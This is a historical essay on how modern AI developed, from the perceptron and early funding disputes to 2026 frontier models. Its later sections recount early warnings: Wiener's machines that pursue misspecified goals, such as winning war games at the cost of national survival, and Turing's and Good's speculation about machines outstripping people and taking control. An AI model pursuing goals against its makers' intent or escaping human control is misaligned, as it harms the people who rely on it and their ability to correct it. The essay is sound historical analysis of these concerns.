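# How Advanced AI Came About: Research Decisions, Funding and Public Events from the Perceptron to 2026

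## What current AI systems are, and the terms needed to follow their history

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as reading, planning, translating or proving a theorem. John McCarthy, then a young professor at Dartmouth College, coined the name in his proposal for a summer workshop there in 1956. For most of the seventy years since, the field produced programs that each did one job, such as playing checkers or reading the amounts on bank checks. A leading system of late 2026 can do many jobs, including writing software, drafting legal documents, finding mathematical proofs and operating a computer. The best known of these systems are OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini.

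The general method for building these systems is public, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes it most plainly. The system is built around a transformer, a neural network design that dates from 2017. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous collection of web pages, code and other text (for Gemini, also images, audio and video). Then they train it further on people's judgements of its answers, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a score rewards the attempts that succeed. Anthropic pays workers to choose between answers, among other tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage in which its models learn to reason at length before they reply. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names the network design or the number of parameters where it describes this training, but it is safe to infer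 that their newest models are also transformers.

Companies now sell these models mostly as agents. An agent is a model run in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model of that name, the model can fill in online forms, update customer records, and install and test software. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes engineering jobs that run for days, in which one model directs hundreds of others, sometimes more than a thousand.

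All this takes machinery on an industrial scale. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics chips at its Stargate site, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The largest AI data centre in operation, which Anthropic and Amazon have at New Carlisle, can supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. (Epoch AI works partly from satellite pictures of cooling equipment, and expects about one estimate in five to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.)

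### Neural networks, training and the symbolic alternative

A neural network consists of many copies of one simple part, the artificial neuron or unit, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts put into mathematical form in 1943. A unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Suppose that a unit has to report whether a small picture shows a 7, and that its three inputs measure the darkness of three spots in the picture: 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, where 0 is white and 1 is black. Its weights are 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3. The sum is

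0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.4) + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.45 − 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.55.

If the threshold is 0.6, the sum falls short and the unit outputs 0, for "not a 7".

Suppose the picture did show a 7. Raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the sum to 0.64, and the output changes to 1. This small change to one weight corrects the wrong answer without any description of what a 7 looks like. The weights and the threshold are the unit's parameters, and training a network means adjusting its parameters over many examples to reduce its error. The perceptron of 1957 had a simple rule for making such corrections in a single layer of weights.

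Larger networks arrange units in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next. A hard threshold makes these networks difficult to train, because a small change to a weight usually has no effect on a unit's output but occasionally switches it completely. Modern units therefore give graded outputs, so a small change to any parameter changes the error slightly. A procedure called back-propagation calculates, for all the parameters at once, which direction of change reduces the error. The training program moves each parameter a small step in that direction, then goes on to the next batch of examples. Google's page for its open models, *Gemma 4 31B*, lists one with 25.2 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026.

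Low error on the training examples proves little by itself, since a network could store them. The network must also perform well on new examples from the same source, an ability that the machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) calls generalization. Researchers therefore hold some data back during training and use it only for testing.

For several decades, a rival approach called symbolic AI had most of the field's prestige. In symbolic AI, programmers write knowledge into the machine as explicit statements and rules, and the program reasons from them by logic. To recognize a handwritten 7, for example, a programmer would begin with code that finds strokes, then write a rule that a digit is a 7 if it has a horizontal stroke at the top and another stroke running down from that stroke's right-hand end. The rule fails when someone from continental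 Europe puts a bar through the stem, so the programmer adds a second rule. Then a 1 with a long flag is mistaken for a 7, and the first rule needs an exception.

A neural network for the same job might take in the 400 numbers of a 20-by-20-pixel image and have ten output units, one for each digit. Its weights start at random, so its first answers are guesses. After training on thousands of images, each labeled with the correct digit, it can read barred sevens if the examples included them, even though no line of the program defines a seven. In the years after 1988, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio built networks that read characters at AT&T Bell Laboratories, and American banks adopted the technique to process checks, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* recounts.

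Each approach has strengths and drawbacks. One can read a symbolic program's rules and see why it gave an answer, but people have to write those rules, and there are always more exceptions to cover. Douglas Lenat began a project called Cyc in 1984 to write down common sense. By 2017 it held 24.5 million rules and was, in IEEE Spectrum's judgement, nowhere near general intelligence. A neural network doesn't need people to write its rules, but it needs more examples and arithmetic than anyone could supply for most of the twentieth century, and the reasons for its answers are hard to read from the numbers inside it. The older approach is still in use. Whenever an agent writes a program and runs it, explicit rules do part of the neural network's work.

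### Predicting the next word

A language model is a network whose examples are text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model's task is to assign a probability to every token that might come next. After "She poured the tea into a", a model might give these figures (invented here):

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| cup | 0.62 |
| mug | 0.21 |
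| pot | 0.06 |
| bucket | 0.01 |
| all others together | 0.10 |

Suppose the sentence in the training text continues with "mug". The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, which here is −ln 0.21, or about 1.56. The error would be zero if the model had given "mug" a probability of 1. Training adjusts the parameters slightly, so that next time the model might give "mug" a probability of 0.25, reducing the error to about 1.39. Pretraining repeats this step across trillions of tokens.

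Training a model to predict the next word doesn't require anyone to label the data. With the digits, a person had to write "7" beside every seven, but in a text the next word is already there and serves as the answer. Hardt and Recht call this general method self-supervision and treat it as a way of turning unlabelled data into ordinary pattern recognition.

To produce text, software picks a token from the list, adds it to the end of the sentence and runs the model again. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro can take in up to a million tokens and write up to 64,000. Predicting the next token is nearly trivial in the tea example, but the same task covers the last line of a proof, the next move in a published chess game and the reply to a question in chemistry. A model can predict those well only if its parameters capture something of the mathematics, the chess or the chemistry. How much they capture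 was an open question for years, and large investments eventually depended on the answer.

A model that has only been pretrained to predict text makes a poor assistant. It may continue a question with three more questions, because web pages often do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) corrects this by rewarding the kind of answer that people prefer.

### Compute, benchmarks and winters

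Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and its unit is the FLOP, one such operation. A rule of thumb gives the size of it. Each parameter costs about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the training program works out the correction. A network with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about

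6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 190 years for this computation, and ten thousand such chips working together perfectly would need a week. Some models, including Gemini 3 Pro, use only part of the network for each token, so only the parameters in use count toward the computation. OpenAI found that the compute used to train the largest models doubled about every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months after that. IEEE Spectrum repeated this figure in 2021, alongside researchers' doubts that such growth could last.

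A benchmark is a fixed task with shared data and a fixed scoring method, which anyone can use to compare systems. Hardt and Recht date the first widely used benchmarks to the late 1980s, when David Aha, a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for a speech recognition test called TIMIT. Researchers had long split data into a training part and a testing part, but now everyone used the same split year after year, so a laboratory could no longer choose test examples that favored its own system. Researchers can no longer use a benchmark to rank the best systems once those systems score near the maximum. OpenAI reports a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

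An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI, or for one approach to it, falls sharply after disappointment. People usually count two. The first came in the 1970s, when the American and British governments cut funding because research results had fallen short of what was promised. The second began in the late 1980s and was a commercial failure. Companies had bought expert systems, which were symbolic programs containing the rules of a profession such as medicine or law, but these needed special hardware that could not compete with cheap desktop computers. According to IEEE Spectrum, neither symbolic AI nor neural networks were fashionable in universities by the 1990s. The term "winter" exaggerates a little, since work continued under other names. Hardt and Recht point out that pattern recognition journals flourished in the 1970s, during the first winter.

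### Eight ingredients and their dates

The parts of a current system entered the field over more than seventy years.

| Ingredient | When it entered | What it does in a system of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning networks | 1957–58, with the perceptron | Store everything the model has learned, as parameters |
| Reinforcement learning | 1950s, in a checkers program; 2024 for long reasoning in language models | Rewards attempts that solve the problem |
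| Word prediction | 1948 in theory; 1970s as a working method at IBM | Turns plain text into training examples |
| Shared tests | Late 1980s | Show which methods work |
| Graphics chips | Late 2000s; famous from 2012 | Do the arithmetic |
| The transformer | 2017 | Relates each token to the others in the text |
| Human feedback | 2017 in experiments; 2022 in a mass product | Makes a text predictor into an assistant |
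| Scale | 2019–20, as a deliberate strategy | Lowers prediction error across all subjects at once |

Three of the eight ideas were in print by 1960. Hardt and Recht go further, arguing that the machine learning of their own day closely resembled the pattern classification of the 1960s, with a few notable additions. They were writing in 2021, mainly about image and speech recognition, and the lower half of the table suggests that the additions mattered more than their description implies. Still, if the central idea was available so early, something else must explain why current systems took so long to arrive.

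Data and hardware explain part of how current AI systems came about. Neural networks needed large amounts of data, which the web supplied incidentally, and cheap computation, which came from chips that companies such as Nvidia had developed for video games. Neither the web nor these chips came out of AI research. But someone still had to decide to spend money on training the networks, often against the prevailing opinion of the field, and those decisions are harder to explain than the hardware.

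### Two kinds of warning

Researchers have warned about AI for as long as they have built it, and their warnings are of two kinds that are easily confused. The first is that AI is oversold, because the machines do less than their makers claim or will take far longer to build. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation", but the first AI winter followed within a decade. Such claims still draw the same criticism. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", referring to artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Axios noted that OpenAI left its users to decide whether the model met the definition.

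The other warning is that AI is dangerous because it does what its makers claim, or more. People may misuse a capable system, or the system may pursue something nobody asked for, which researchers call misalignment. In 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because its abilities had jumped, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

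The two warnings, that AI is oversold and that it is dangerous, imply opposite views of what the machines can do. The first has tended to come with calls for less funding, and the second with calls for more control. Later systems show whether a charge of overselling was right, and sometimes it was not. In 2021 IEEE Spectrum wrote that deep-learning systems serve narrow purposes and cannot carry their abilities from one task to another, which is not true of the leading models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell today. A warning of danger is harder to check, because if no disaster comes, the fear may have been unfounded or the precautions may have worked. When a company warns that its own product is dangerous, it also tells customers and investors how powerful the product is, so people who think AI is oversold may take the warning as more salesmanship.

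## The perceptron and the contest for research money, 1957–1971

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, wanted to know how a brain comes to recognize things, and he tried to find out by building a machine that could. Rosenblatt (1958) reported in the laboratory's magazine that the Office of Naval Research (ONR), the US Navy's science funder, began supporting the project in July 1957, after it had been running there for more than a year. His design, which he called the perceptron, was supposed to form its own categories from visual input. He told The New Yorker that a digital computer needed specialists to prepare its problems and spoon-feed them to it.

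### How the machine learned

The finished machine, the Mark I, filled a room. Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory's *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* dates from February 1960. Olazaran's doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), draws on interviews with people from both sides of the later quarrel and describes the machine's parts. A grid of 400 light sensors detected the image. Wires ran from the sensors, largely at random, to 512 association units, each of which took signals from up to 40 sensors and switched on if enough of them were active. The association units fed eight response units, which gave the machine's answer. Only the connections between the association and response units could change. The weight of each of these connections was set by a variable resistor, much like a volume knob, with a small electric motor to turn it.

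A response unit fires when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than its threshold. Rosenblatt's first design strengthened whatever units had been active. The rule that made the perceptron famous, which he published in 1960, changes the weights only when the unit makes an error. If the unit should have fired and did not, the rule adds a fixed amount to the weight of every active input. If it fired and should not have, the rule subtracts that amount.

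Suppose a response unit has four inputs, a threshold of 0.5 and a correction step of 0.2. It should fire when shown a picture of a square, which turns on inputs A, B and D.

| Input | State | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | on | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | on | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| C | off | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | on | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Before the correction, the sum is 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the unit does not fire. Afterwards the sum is 0.6 + 0.0 + 0.3 = 0.9, and the unit fires. (The same rule can adjust the threshold, if one treats it as the weight of an extra input that is always on.) The correction may make the unit give the wrong answer to another picture, which then needs its own correction. But Rosenblatt showed that if any setting of the weights gives the right answer to every picture, the rule will reach such a setting after a finite number of corrections.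 Marvin Minsky, who became the perceptron's best-known critic, said that he had not believed this at first and admired Rosenblatt for guessing it.

The theorem has a large "if" in it. For some tasks no setting of the weights exists, and the simplest example is exclusive-or: fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. The four possible cases make four demands:

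- neither input on, stay silent: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first on, fire: w₁ > θ
- only the second on, fire: w₂ > θ
- both on, stay silent: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third demands gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least zero, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth demand, so training cannot find weights that meet all four.

Adding a unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. With weights of 1 on the two direct connections and a threshold of 0.5, the output unit then gets all four cases right. The Mark I's association units formed a middle layer of this kind, but their wiring was random and fixed, so the layer contained a useful unit only by chance. Nobody had a rule that could also train the middle layer.

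### The press event of July 1958

ONR announced its support for the perceptron to reporters in Washington in July 1958. The Mark I did not exist yet, so Rosenblatt ran the perceptron as a program on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704, a $2 million computer. The program received squares placed at random on the left or right of a field and had to report the side. It was right in 97 of 100 trials, and Rosenblatt said it had learned the difference after 30 or 40 squares.

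This was about the easiest task one could choose for a perceptron, which sorts pictures by how much they overlap on its sensors. Two squares on the left activate many of the same sensors, while a square on the left and a square on the right share none. Olazaran points out that the program could not have told squares from triangles of similar size if both had appeared on either side at random. Rosenblatt hoped to overcome this by training on many examples in many positions, and his theory predicted that a small perceptron would correctly classify about 85 percent of circles and squares it had never seen. By 1962 he had conceded that the simplest perceptrons could not recognize a shape learned in one part of the field when it appeared in another part and activated none of the same sensors.

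The press covered the perceptron without such reservations. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". A second Times article appeared on July 13, and its headline, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, was "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". The New Yorker called the perceptron the first serious rival to the human brain.

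Rosenblatt (1962) listed the coverage among the reasons for his project's bad reputation with other scientists, and compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". His complaint was partly fair. In his own article of summer 1958 he claimed nothing like the walking or the self-reproduction, but he did introduce a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control", and he looked ahead to automatic translators, automatic pilots and a robot passenger for spacecraft. The reporters left out his warning, near the end of the article, that such speculation could not yet be evaluated and that practical applications were not close.

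Marshall Yovits, who managed the grant at ONR, did not regret the publicity. He told Olazaran that a government agency has to issue press releases, that the public has a right to know what it pays for, and that publicity for good work brings more support. But he resented the reaction at MIT, where, he said, many people disparaged everything Rosenblatt did and much of what ONR did to help him. They complained that Rosenblatt oversold his machine. They did not raise the danger of thinking machines, although Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good were raising it in the same period.

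### What ARPA paid for

The rival approach, symbolic AI, began with less money. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). A year later John McCarthy and Minsky, two assistant professors, started an AI project at MIT under a spoken agreement with the head of its military-funded electronics laboratory. He gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and they agreed to supervise some of his graduate students.

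The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 led the Pentagon to set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), which opened an office for computing in 1962. The office's head, J. C. R. Licklider, argued that AI was a key to better military command and control. At MIT the office paid for Project MAC, which worked mainly on letting many people share one computer. Project MAC passed roughly a third of its $2.3 million a year, or about $770,000, to AI, with few specific objectives attached. The office also built up the group around Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and, after McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1963, a third centre there. In 1965 it raised Stanford's allocation enough to pay for better computers and five large team projects. Living Internet's *IPTO*, a history of the office, puts the budgets of the groups it supported at thirty to forty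 times a normal research grant. Newell later said that nothing like it "had been in our wildest imaginings". ARPA supplied some 75 percent of all American funding for AI in the ten years from 1964, according to a figure Olazaran takes from the sociologist James Fleck.

ONR's programs were much smaller. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there throughout the period, recalled that it had sums of $40,000 or $50,000 available, about a fifteenth of MIT's share of one ARPA project. But a colleague at Cornell University, where Rosenblatt had moved in 1959, remembered him having hundreds of thousands of dollars a year at his peak. The two recollections are hard to reconcile unless he had several grants at once. By the middle of the 1960s, Rosenblatt wanted a much larger machine and could not find anyone to pay for it.

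Olazaran's interviewees gave several reasons. Yovits thought a bigger perceptron would have been pointless, because the small one worked "in a simple way" and had no future beyond that. Denicoff said Rosenblatt never offered a large enough practical payoff. Denicoff's reason seems somewhat at odds with the National Research Council's account, in which Minsky, McCarthy and Newell spent their first ten or fifteen years on ARPA money essentially free of immediate applications. Perhaps Licklider had already promised a payoff on their behalf through his argument about command and control. Rosenblatt also lacked a security clearance, which the military had refused him because of his part in a peace movement during the Korean War, though Yovits says ONR managed to work with him anyway.

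### Minsky, Papert and the book of 1969

Minsky had written his doctoral dissertation on neural networks in 1954, before he turned to symbolic programs. He and Rosenblatt had attended the same high school in the Bronx, and people in computing remembered their arguments at conferences as entertaining to watch. Around 1963, when the mathematician Seymour Papert arrived at MIT, he and Minsky decided to work out exactly what perceptrons could not do.

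Minsky and Papert have both said that money was part of the reason. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" although the existing ones were not making progress, and that this was when he and Papert began working on the theory. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admits to "some hostility" behind the research and says that part of the drive came from seeing funds and effort wasted on misleading attempts at practical applications. He adds that they were mostly motivated by a wish to bring some rigor to a field that judged its machines by enthusiasm. There is no reason to doubt either motive, and the years they spent on proofs are consistent with the second.

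The result was *Perceptrons*, published in 1969. Its theorems go well beyond exclusive-or because they cover machines with a fixed layer of association units, such as the Mark I. Minsky and Papert asked how much of the picture a single association unit must be connected to for the machine to succeed. To compute parity, meaning whether the number of lit points is odd or even, the machine needs at least one unit connected to every point. It then loses the attraction of the design, which was that it combined many small local observations.

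Their other main example was connectedness, or whether a figure is all one piece. A figure might consist of three long horizontal bars, one above the other, with a short link at each end. Each link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. The argument assumes that no association unit is wide enough to cover both ends.

The exclusive-or argument also applies to this figure. When both links are in the upper position, the bottom bar is loose, so the machine must not classify the figure as connected, and the sum S must not exceed θ. Moving only the left link down connects the figure and changes the sum by some amount a. S + a must therefore exceed θ, so a is positive. Moving only the right link down also connects the figure, so its contribution b is likewise positive. Since no unit takes input from both ends, moving both links down changes the sum by a + b, and S + a + b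 is larger than θ. The machine therefore classifies the figure as connected, although the top bar is now loose.

Minsky and Papert had no such proof for networks with more than one trainable layer. They offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block, a mathematician, replied to Minsky and Papert in 1970. He wrote that people cannot tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, or which of the two spirals on the book's cover is connected, so a model of human perception should not be expected to do better. He also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated the simplest perceptron as the finished design, when its builders regarded it as a temporary step. The first objection is clever but weaker than the second, because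 Rosenblatt himself had listed separating a figure from its background among the most baffling obstacles he faced.

### Did the book kill neural networks?

The dates contradict the story, told in AI ever since, that *Perceptrons* proved neural networks useless and that funding then stopped. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to show the limits of a single layer, noted that more layers would remove them, and said that no general method for training those layers existed. In 1962, Rosenblatt included the training of earlier layers in a published list of fifteen unsolved problems. Most decisively, according to Olazaran's evidence, researchers on the other two large American projects had given up on neural networks before the book came out.

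One was at Stanford University, where Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had published their own learning rule in 1960. It makes corrections in proportion to the error, and it too could train only one layer. Widrow told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried" to train more layers but never succeeded. By about 1965 he had found that the same rule worked very well in antennas that tune out interference, so he turned to that work instead. Engineers later built the rule into telephone modems and echo cancellers through Bell Laboratories.

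The other project, at the Stanford Research Institute, had a machine called Minos. Its leader, Charles Rosen, recalled, "Our group never solved the problem of training more than one layer," which he called the most critical problem. With money running out, the group hired one of Minsky's former students to teach its members LISP, the programming language of symbolic AI. After up to two years of trying, it persuaded ARPA to fund Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its movements by symbolic reasoning.

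Olazaran collected these recollections in 1989, when neural networks were back in fashion and most of the speakers had reputations to protect. But documents from 1961 and 1962, written without hindsight, describe the same technical problem. A better objection is that Minsky's criticisms had circulated since the late 1950s. Rosen said that they "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business", so the critics may well have hastened the crisis even though the book did not start it.

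Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, traces the official reading of the book, as proof that the whole approach had to be abandoned, to symbolic AI researchers' need to establish their approach as the legitimate way to do AI. He seems right about the reading but is less convincing about the mathematics. In his thesis he maintains that nothing in the criticism was intrinsically compelling, yet the theorems on parity and connectedness are correct, and Block did not dispute them. Neither side could settle the guess about deeper networks in 1969. Papert never conceded much. He wrote that people in AI had appropriated the book as proof that neural networks were "universally bad", when more than half of it dealt with things perceptrons can do. He also noted that when a network with a middle layer finally learned exclusive-or in the 1980s,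 it needed 2,232 rounds of training.

The book probably kept people from returning to perceptron research. Minsky said in 1981 that ten years had passed without another significant paper on the subject. He blamed this on the book's thoroughness, since he and Papert had proved all the easy results and left nothing for students to do. Meanwhile, the rest of AI prospered. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes a research community that grew steadily through the 1970s.

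Rosenblatt continued his research with a perceptron called Tobermory, named after a talking cat in a story by Saki. It was meant to see a mouse cross the room, hear it squeak and say aloud what it was. His grants shrank as Congress began to demand that the Pentagon's research serve a direct military need, and in his last months he had very little funding left. He died in a sailing accident on Chesapeake Bay on July 11, 1971, his forty-third birthday.

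## The first warnings about machine intelligence, 1951–1976

While the perceptron's critics at MIT thought that its makers promised too much, a few mathematicians worried about what would follow if somebody succeeded in building a thinking machine. Alan Turing raised the matter on The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) argued that once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. People should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as Samuel Butler had imagined in his novel *Erewhon*. Turing did not separately argue that greater ability would lead to control.

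### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began with IBM's existing checkers programs. These scored each possible move by weighting features such as pieces gained and mobility, and periodically adjusted the weights to fit the games they had won. After 10 to 20 hours, such a program could beat the person who had written it. Wiener argued that the programmer might eventually work out why it played as it did, but perhaps not until long after the game was over.

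In checkers the delay does no harm. But Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. He then imagined a machine that learns nuclear strategy from war games. If the rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. In both examples the machine does what its makers told it to. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

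Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, published a refutation in Science that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and, except when it malfunctions, puts out only what people have put into it. Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these".

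Most of this does not refute Wiener's argument. The bottle factory has no will either, yet it ruins its owner by carrying out his intention. The subsidiary intentions are less reassuring than Samuel meant them to be, because a machine that works out its own intermediate steps may find some that the programmer would have forbidden if he had thought of them.

Samuel and Wiener disagreed about whether people would understand machine intelligence in time to control it. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature for Fortune magazine, sets out Samuel's view at length. Samuel held that people would have to understand intelligence better before they could instruct a machine in it, so their control would grow along with the machine's abilities. Wiener expected the understanding to come too late. Neural networks have since proved Wiener right on this point, because training can give a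 network abilities that its makers cannot explain. Samuel allowed one exception, that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of people, but he thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added an estimate that the parts would cost more than a quintillion dollars, at 5 cents a neuron and 1 cent a connection. But the article also gives the brain 10 billion neurons with an average of 100 connections each, which at those prices would cost about $10.5 billion.

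Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, described Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and called his fears "largely unjustified". That was a fair account of the twenty years since Wiener's warning. The warning applied to machines that people cannot interrupt, and the owner of a real bottle factory could always check the warehouse and stop production.

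According to Pessimists Archive, a newsletter sceptical of such alarms, newspapers put Wiener's warning in headlines and treated him as a better-educated version of Butler. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, sees the article as the beginning of a decade of unease about machines, also evident in films such as *Dr. Strangelove*. Burck was calmer. When two other scientists warned that military computers might react too fast for the people nominally in charge, he answered that people were unlikely to overlook the danger now that someone had warned them of it.

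### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes at Bletchley Park during the war, wrote the report *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* in 1959. Its central claim, quoted in lukeprog's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), was that a good enough machine could start designing a better one and set off an "explosion". Good thought the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

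Good published the best-known version of his argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do better still. Good called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument depends on how hard each improvement is compared with the one before. If the difficulty grows faster than the ability to design machines, progress slows down, and Good's definition does not rule that out.

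Good also had a reason to expect the first such machine soon. Muehlhauser (2016), who collected early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, quotes it from a 1962 paper. Good noted that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but that only about a million of those years were spent in human form. He inferred that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine baby would then cost many times more than the lizard, and a baby Newton only a little more than an ordinary baby. One could teach the young Newton how it was made and ask it for a larger and cheaper design. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. His inference is doubtful because it assumes that things that took evolution longer are harder to engineer. Computers played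 good checkers long before anyone could build a machine with the abilities of a lizard. By 1970 Good had moved his date to around 1994.

### Five days at Villa Serbelloni

Donald Michie, Good's best friend at Bletchley, directed the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at Edinburgh University. "Machine intelligence" was a common British name for AI. In August 1970 he began asking the Rockefeller Foundation, which had paid for the Dartmouth workshop, to support a meeting on the risks of his field. The foundation agreed and housed the participants at Villa Serbelloni, its conference centre on Lake Como, from June 11 to 15, 1972. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from the foundation's archive and Michie's papers.

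Ten men took part. Michie, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, John Alan Robinson of Syracuse, and Cordell Green and John McCarthy of Stanford came from universities. Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will at IBM and Takayasu Ito at Mitsubishi Electric. Taylor had earlier run the ARPA office that paid for much of American AI. Michie also invited Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, as a "lay assessor". Michie insisted that his wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, was a genuine member of the conference, but the villa's director counted her among the wives and Green left her out of his outline of the discussion. The villa's director also remarked that the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

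Michie first called the meeting "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", but it took place as "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research". The new title no longer implied that particular people were responsible and might have to change what they did. Under it, speakers could forecast good and bad effects of the research without deciding who should act.

The group nevertheless drew up a detailed list of dangers. People might lose freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control of systems too complex to understand. Automatic networks might run cities without regard for human values. Machine intelligence might provide "aids for political megalomaniacs", or help turn a democracy into a tyranny by improving techniques of detection, persuasion and coercion. The last item was "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence". The group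 also foresaw people merging with intelligent computers into "mixed societies", but could not agree whether that would be good or bad.

Michie handed out a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last. The questions covered when machines would approach adult human intelligence, on a scale from five to fifty years, whether they would enhance or weaken human intellectual and cultural life, and whether there was a significant risk of "an ultimate 'take-over'". At the end all the members signed a short conclusion. In it they acknowledged that computing and automation were already having important social consequences, but held that machine intelligence itself needed more time to develop. They proposed no action.

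### Was 1972 too early?

Powell says the group was disingenuous in pleading that it was too early. She argues that it speculated freely and postponed only what might restrict research. She traces this partly to faith in the technology. In his prepared speech, McCarthy promised that AI would help people foresee the effects of different policies, which made waiting for better machines look like a way of dealing with their risks. Powell also points to money, because Michie knew by early 1972 that a report on British AI by the mathematician James Lighthill threatened his funding. Michie's April 1971 plan for the meeting had mentioned only threats, including unemployment and military dangers, but Green's write-up of the discussion gave about as much room to benefits as to risks.

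The participants could have defended themselves on several grounds. Only Michie and Landin worked at British universities, so Lighthill's report hardly explains why the Americans signed. Michie seems to have wanted to pursue the subject, since he asked for £4,000 for a two-year study and tried to hold further conferences in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not find enough money or participants. It would also have been hard to write useful rules for machines that did not exist, and the systems that later raised these problems work by methods the group had not considered. Powell's evidence about McCarthy is weak on one point. She takes his remark that it was "too early to speculate" from a page of a book by Margaret Boden that also says he refused to attend, which Powell herself shows to be false.

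These replies are reasonable about a take-over by machines, but they do not address everything on the list. In 1972, a government could keep files on its citizens without a human-level machine, and the group itself had suggested controls on access to large databases.

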